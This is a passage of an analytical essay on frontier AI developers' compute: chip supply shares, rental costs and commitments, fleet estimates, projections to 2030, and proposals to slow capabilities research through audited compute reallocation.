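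The 70% figure for Nvidia is harder to support. If AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, and Nvidia has 70%, then Google, Amazon and AMD share 16%, or about 340,000 wafers a year at the output TSMC had reached by June 2026. 22V Research (2026) reports that Broadcom, on its September earnings call, put Anthropic's demand at 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would take 275,000 wafers and leave only about 65,000 for Google's own TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD. Patel's ratio is for Nvidia's Rubin, and TPUs may need less silicon. TSMC may also make more N3 wafers in 2027, and some designers will move to N2. Still, Nvidia's share will probably be below 70% if Broadcom delivers what it has promised. Outsiders can't check this because TSMC doesn't publish its customers' shares of each node.

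### Most developers rent

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

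A developer that rents late pays more. Patel says OpenAI signed mostly five-year contracts with many suppliers, including one that had never built a data centre, while Anthropic ordered less than it might need because it feared bankruptcy if revenue fell short. Anthropic's revenue then grew rapidly. By March 2026, some AI developers were paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost their owners about $1.40 an hour over five years.

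Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The share rose to 58% in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About $5 billion of the third-quarter compute bill, or half, was for short-term compute, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) blames this spending for turning a $974 million operating profit into a loss.

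Long contracts don't remove the risk entirely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX, another competitor, rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Willison (2026) quotes a clause in SpaceX's share prospectus that lets either side leave on 90 days' notice.

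Announced capacity also takes time to come online. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* cites a count by The Information that Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and September 2026, including 11 from Amazon and Google. But of the 5 gigawatts that Amazon may supply, Anthropic expected nearly 1 to be running on Amazon's Trainium chips by the end of 2026.

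### What the largest developers have

Epoch AI estimates the compute that the five largest American developers can use, whoever owns it, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
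| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Together they had about 1.5 million at the end of 2024, or 21% of all the AI compute sold by then, and 6.1 million a year later, or 31%. OpenAI's own share grew 1.6-fold, from about 5.5% to 8.7%, close to the 1.5-fold annual growth that Dean had forecast for the leading company.

SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable, because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it runs. The figure for Anthropic is based on 1.4 gigawatts, a number OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about Anthropic. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap between the two companies, though Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and it uses cheaper chips.

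The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips among different uses. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's working fleet, with a range of 32 to 67%, after allowing for the Gemini models that Cloud customers use. Meta uses roughly half of its fleet to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

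All these numbers are a year old, and most of the developers have grown a great deal since. In March 2026 Patel expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of the year and OpenAI slightly more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. Spending at that rate would rent 3 to 4 gigawatts at $10 to 13 billion per gigawatt per year, the range used in Patel's interview. With spending growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would pass 5 gigawatts around the end of December, so Patel's forecast looks about right. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

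SpaceXAI's available compute has grown less than its parent's fleet. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's fleet at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of them and Google's contract covers roughly another 280,000.

### Serving, experiments and training runs

OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute spending on research and development, which corresponds to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that Anthropic also used more than half of its compute spending this way. The evidence on Google is weaker. Its parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion of shared costs that went mostly to AI research, and Epoch AI infers from this that DeepMind may have used about a million H100-equivalents for research. Epoch AI gives no such split for Meta's lab or SpaceXAI.

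Serving customers has probably taken a larger share since then, because revenue has grown so fast. In March, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need another 4 gigawatts just to serve customers if its yearly revenue grew by $60 billion. At that ratio, its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, would have required 4.5 gigawatts, more than it could have rented with everything it spent on compute. Anthropic must therefore be earning more from each gigawatt than Patel assumed. Newer chips help, because capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw compute.

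Research also uses far more compute than the final training run. According to Our World in Data, the largest run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, though about half of notable models have no estimate. At 40% of peak speed, OpenAI's entire December 2025 fleet could have done that work in 8 days with 8-bit numbers or 16 days with 16-bit numbers. Spread over three and a half months, the run would have occupied 7 to 15% of the fleet. The rest of the research compute goes to experiments, smaller models and failed runs.

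This leaves room for training runs to grow faster than the fleet:

growth of the largest run = growth of the fleet × growth of the fraction used for the run

If a developer's fleet triples every year and its largest run grows fivefold, the fraction of the fleet used by that run grows 1.67-fold a year. If the developer is willing to give at most a quarter of its fleet to one run, it reaches that limit after one year starting from 15%, or after about two and a half years starting from 7%. This is roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years.

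After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the fleet. A developer could use more than a quarter of its fleet for the run, but chips used for training bring in no revenue until the model is finished, and the developer needs revenue from customers to pay for its next batch of chips. It also learns how to train a large model from experiments, so cutting them risks wasting the run. Training for six months instead of three and a half would multiply the run's compute by another 1.7, but this gain is available only once and would delay the model.

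### Three cases to 2030

The following cases all start from a developer like OpenAI, with 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. It added 3.5 million of them that year, 12% of all those sold. At $36,000 each, including the data centre, they cost $126 billion. Cloud companies pay most of this at first and recover it as rent, but the table calls it the developer's budget. The numbers are yearly growth factors:

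| Factor | Supply-limited | Demand flat after 2028 | Growth in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories' total output | 1.25 | 1.25 to 2028, then spare capacity | 1.31 |
| AI's share of that output | 1 (stays at a quarter) | 1 to 2028 | 1.41 (a quarter to all) |
| Compute per mm² | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| AI compute sold | 1.7 | 1.7 to 2028, then set by budgets | 2.5 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 to 2028, 1.68 in 2029, 1.4 in 2030 | 1.4 |
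| Developer's budget | 1.31 | 1.31 to 2028, then flat or halved | 1.79 |

Output here means what the world's EUV tools can print, and the 1.31 assumes that tools also get 5% faster each year. While supply is the limit, compute per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.3 a year because scarce memory keeps prices high. The 1.68 for 2029 is the usual 1.4 multiplied by 1.2, as suppliers accept lower margins. The developer keeps buying 12% of new chips, except when its budget sets the amount, and retires none. Its largest training run lasts three and a half months at 40% of peak 8-bit speed and uses 10% of its chips in 2026, then 25% from 2028.

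| Case | Budget in 2030 | H100-equivalents bought in 2030 | Fleet at end of 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-limited | $370 billion | 29 million | 68 million | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Budget flat after 2028 | $215 billion | 24 million | 62 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Budget halved in 2029, then flat | $108 billion | 12 million | 42 million | 0.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Growth in both | $1,280 billion | 137 million | 227 million | 4.1 × 10²⁹ |

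If supply is the limit, the fleet grows about 1.9-fold a year on average. The largest run grows 3.4-fold in 2027 and 3-fold in 2028, while its share of the fleet is still rising. After that it grows 1.8-fold a year. This is close to OpenAI's plans. 龙 reports that OpenAI has a target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, and 68 million H100-equivalents would need about 34 gigawatts if they were all as efficient as Rubin.

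The developer's share of new AI compute might rise above 12%. Patel thought OpenAI would have access to a quarter of the Blackwell processors deployed in 2026. If the developer's share rose to 20% by 2030, it would buy 50 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 29 million. But its rivals are also trying to increase their shares, and they can't all do so at once.

Flat demand only slightly reduces the developer's compute if its budget holds. In 2029 the price of compute falls by 40%, so the same $215 billion buys 17 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what the developer would have bought if supply had stayed the limit. Its fleet in 2030 is only 8% smaller than it would have been in that case.

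But the budget may shrink, because a developer buys chips mainly to serve growth in demand, and lenders finance them because they expect that growth. A 40% fall in price lets the developer buy more compute only if its budget falls by less than 40%. If the budget halves, as American telecoms investment did between 2000 and 2003, the developer buys 8.5 million H100-equivalents in 2029, fewer than in 2028.

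Anthropic shows how exposed a developer can be to a slowdown in demand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall due in the year from October 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based" and much of it not under long-term contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, expects great pressure on its margins if customers' demand slows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, which gives it some cushion.

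Long contracts also reduce how much a developer gains from falling prices. A developer that signed a five-year contract in 2027 would still be paying 2027 prices in 2030, while a rival with fewer commitments could rent the same chips for much less. Committing early has been an advantage only because rental prices rose.

The last case assumes that AI chip sales keep growing at their recent rate of about 2.5 times a year, and is best read as an upper limit. By 2030 it would use every EUV tool in the world, leaving none to make chips for phones or PCs. If other buyers' spending grew as fast as this developer's, the world would spend about $11 trillion on AI systems in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world's current economic output.

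### Choosing to train less

Developers may also choose not to use all their compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

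Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other developers are not waiting. If Anthropic's runs are like GPT-6 Astra, most of its research compute would not have gone to the main run anyway. The delay is still more than Mowshowitz expected in October, after he read Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that it would not slow down on its own.

A larger slowdown would have to cut the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers move compute from improving capabilities to other uses and publish the split. In its example, the policy lowers capabilities research from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. If a developer's fleet triples every year, growth would undo a single cut of that size in about 13 months, because 20% of the larger fleet would then equal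 66% of the old one. The share would have to keep falling to hold research compute constant.

Outsiders could not detect the change by tracking chip purchases, because the developer would keep buying and running the same chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to log each job with its chip type and hours. They think simple logs would be too easy to falsify, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6% even if a company tried to cheat.
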